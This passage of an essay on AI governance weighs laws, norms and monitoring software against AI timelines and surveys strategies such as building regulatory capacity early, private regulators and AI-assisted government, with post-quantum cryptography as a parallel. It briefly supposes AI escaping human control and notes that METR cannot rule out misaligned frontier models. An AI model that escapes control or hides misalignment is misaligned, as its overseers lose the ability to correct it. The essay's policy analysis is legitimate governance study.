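| Chance of enough time, long forecast | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| **Expected benefit, long forecast** | **5.9** | **21.6** | **25.7** |

Under the short forecast, for example, the law's expected benefit is 30 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 8.1. The long forecast is close to that of Erdil, who gives a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years and expects full automation around 2040.

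The law has the largest benefit under the short forecast, and the norm does under the long one. If the two forecasts get equal weight, the expected benefit is 14.9 for the law, 14.3 for the norm and 5.9 for the software. The law's expected benefit is higher than the norm's if the short forecast gets more than about 44% of the weight. The software's benefit hardly changes between the forecasts, so arguments about AI timelines are mostly irrelevant to whether a company should install it.

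The law's lead in the table depends on the unstated assumption that parliament will pass it. If the chance of passage is only 50%, the law's expected benefit under the short forecast halves to about 4.1, and the software comes out ahead. Real AI laws have taken from one year to more than seven, so the three-year lead time is also uncertain.

### What the formula leaves out

The most obvious omission is how much money or effort each measure takes. Suppose the software takes 1 unit, the law 4 and the norm 10. Under the long forecast, each unit spent on the software brings a benefit of 5.9, compared with 5.4 for the law and 2.6 for the norm. The software is then the best use of the first unit, but a company can install it only once, so the law is the best use of the next four.

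The measures also depend on one another. A measure that companies adopt can give legislators something to copy, as the companies' safety frameworks did in California, but the formula doesn't count this benefit.

Some fast measures give slower ones more time to take effect. Lifland and colleagues think it is urgent to pause or slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. If a temporary slowdown raised the law's chance of arriving in time from 0.3 to 0.5 under the short forecast, the law's expected benefit would rise from 8.1 to 13.5. That gain of 5.4 would be nearly as large as the whole benefit of the monitoring software, even if the slowdown itself prevented no incidents. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

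The formula treats survival as a fixed number, although a measure that has to last longer has more chances to fail. If monitoring software has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 21% chance of lasting 15. The table therefore probably overrates fast measures under the long forecast, unless someone keeps renewing them.

It also counts a late measure as worthless. That is reasonable for an irreversible catastrophe but not for problems like smog or fraud, where a law that comes five years late still prevents later harm.

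### Working only on what fits short timelines

One response to short forecasts is to drop any project that might not finish in time. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, discussed a version of this when a reader suggested that ideas for improving institutions in general, such as prediction markets and better voting systems, might take decades to mature, while advanced AI could come much sooner. Karnofsky agreed that this mismatch was a big problem, and also thought it very hard to predict what a general reform would do in the long run. He preferred to work out which specific measures would reduce the largest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help people adopt them.

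Karnofsky still saw value in long projects. He called better institutions a good goal and was excited about some of the work. His second reason would apply even if AI were 50 years away, because a new voting system might still produce worse decisions about AI.

The reader answered that slow reforms still belong in a portfolio, in case advanced AI arrives in the second half of the century. The table partly supports this, since dropping the norm loses an expected benefit of 2.9 if the short forecast is right and 25.7 if the long one is. But covering several timescales depends more on having different people in the field than on each person dividing their effort. An engineer at an AI company can do little about professional licensing, and a law professor can do little about this month's monitoring software, so each may reasonably work on one timescale.

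### Keeping options open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, that some government oversight will be unavoidable, and that building the capacity for it takes years.

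Most of the proposals are about information and staff. Developers would report safety results to the government, and the law would protect employees who warn it of serious dangers even when no one has broken a law. Governments would hire more technical experts than they currently need, and might keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. An agency would define which models count as frontier models, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature can. The fixed $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have become outdated within months, when DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

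This strategy shortens the lead time of a law that doesn't exist yet. In the earlier example of a testing law, an agency that already had its engineers and test procedure would cut the lead time from 46 months to 22. Even so, a push begun in December 2026 would last until October 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outdo the best human researchers. Under the shortest forecasts, even capacity that a government starts building now may come too late.

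Some critics want strict rules now and say the proposal doesn't go far enough. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, that early rules are hard to change, and that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of passing soon. Libertarians worry that a regulator with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock grant that they can't rule this out, and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They left wider emergency powers off their list, citing the US government's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of how such powers could be abused. Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies may benefit too, since a sudden public demand for regulation would do them less damage if a competent agency were ready to respond.

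Winter and Bullock's claim about money is less convincing. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on keeping options open, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. But expertise and time are also scarce. Governments struggle to hire AI experts, as Winter and Bullock themselves describe, and legislators can consider only so many bills. Agencies have limited capacity too. When OSHA hurried one standard through, its other standards stalled.

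An option is also useless if nobody exercises it. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met, which would remove the need for a new vote during a crisis. The condition is hard to write, as Anthropic found with the ambiguous thresholds in its own policy.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, connects the same strategy to windows of opportunity. He recommends preparing detailed proposals and building bipartisan support before a crisis, so that the next administration revises new institutions instead of abolishing them. He notes that the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik. He also suggests starting technical bodies outside government, where they can grow faster, and bringing them in later. Even cheap steps can be slow, though.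 Watney estimates that a fully capable federal AI testing centre would cost about $84 million a year, and he blames inertia and low political priority for the failure to fund it.

### Relying on private governance first

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years but opposes most early regulation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he argued that nobody yet understands AI's technical or economic form well enough to govern it, and that a premature rule could lock society into a bad course. For example, lawmakers might focus on AI escaping human control, only to find that the greater danger was a few companies holding too much power. Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its narrower successor, SB 53, after new models impressed him.

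Ball proposes a kind of scheme in which the government would certify private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies that chose to join. Such regulators can hire at market salaries and rewrite their standards without a vote. Section 230 also provides some historical support for his fear of lock-in.

Winter and Bullock agree that private bodies should do much of the work, but note that Ball's own scheme needs a skilled government office to certify them and remove the bad ones. A private regulator also can't force a company to join or stay, and even the nuclear operators' institute was slow to gain authority over its members. Private governance is therefore a good way to start quickly, but governments still need to build public capacity at the same time.

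### Using AI to speed up institutions

If AI speeds up research, it might also speed up government. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. They recommend, among other things, using AI early to improve how people reason and make decisions. In another interview with Wiblin, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra similarly proposed that society plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates, starting when AI begins to automate its own research.

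Ball has tried this on a small scale. While drafting the Action Plan, he asked AI models to list every legal power the government had on a given issue, which he says they do very well. He told Wiblin that young government staff everywhere use AI for advice, often on personal accounts because freedom-of-information law could make their questions public. Some use it to draft statutes. The models handle standard clauses well but make mistakes when drafting a whole law.

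He nevertheless expects government to adopt AI slowly, because privacy rules, purchasing procedures and accounting get in the way. An agency that has cut its staff, for example, may be unable to spend the leftover salary money on AI, which comes out of its technology budget. Institutions are thus slowed partly by their own rules and procedures, which somebody has to change before AI can help much.

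AI also shortens some stages of a measure more than others. It could help a regulator collect evidence and write a test procedure, which took OSHA years. It can't give a government public consent or make rival countries agree on what counts as a breach of a treaty. Letting AI write the rules for AI is also risky while METR still can't confidently rule out that the best models are misaligned. People would need to check the drafts, and their checking could become the new bottleneck. Still, using AI this way is the only one of the four strategies that becomes more powerful as AI does, so it usefully complements the others if forecasts keep shortening.

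### Post-quantum cryptography

Replacing the internet's encryption is a good example of slow work that began early. Much of that encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. Nobody had such a machine in 2016 or knew when one would exist, but that December the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers to submit replacements. Researchers spent years trying to break the submissions, and in 2022 they broke two of the more advanced candidates on ordinary computers, one of them in about an hour. NIST issued the first three standards in August 2024.

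The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the case for starting early as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and hospitals need ten years to switch to new encryption, hospitals have to start 30 years before anyone can break the current encryption, because a thief can copy the records now and read them later. A distant or uncertain threat can therefore justify starting at once.

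On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said that the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, so both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). If NIST had started work on the standards only that month and taken as long as before, none would have been ready until August 2034.

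Early work doesn't guarantee lasting protection. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some mathematical problems in the same general family as those behind two of the standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break either standard, but they expect the attack to improve. The panel still advised continuing the switch.

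NIST also had an easier task than most people who work on AI governance. Its goal was clear, few people opposed it, and cryptographers agreed on how to test a candidate algorithm, by attacking it. Nobody can prepare a professional norm this way and keep it until it is needed. The closest equivalents in AI are technical methods for measuring whether a system is robust and for checking what the chips in a data centre are doing. Researchers can develop both before any law or treaty requires them. The lack of agreed measurement methods has already helped to delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI.
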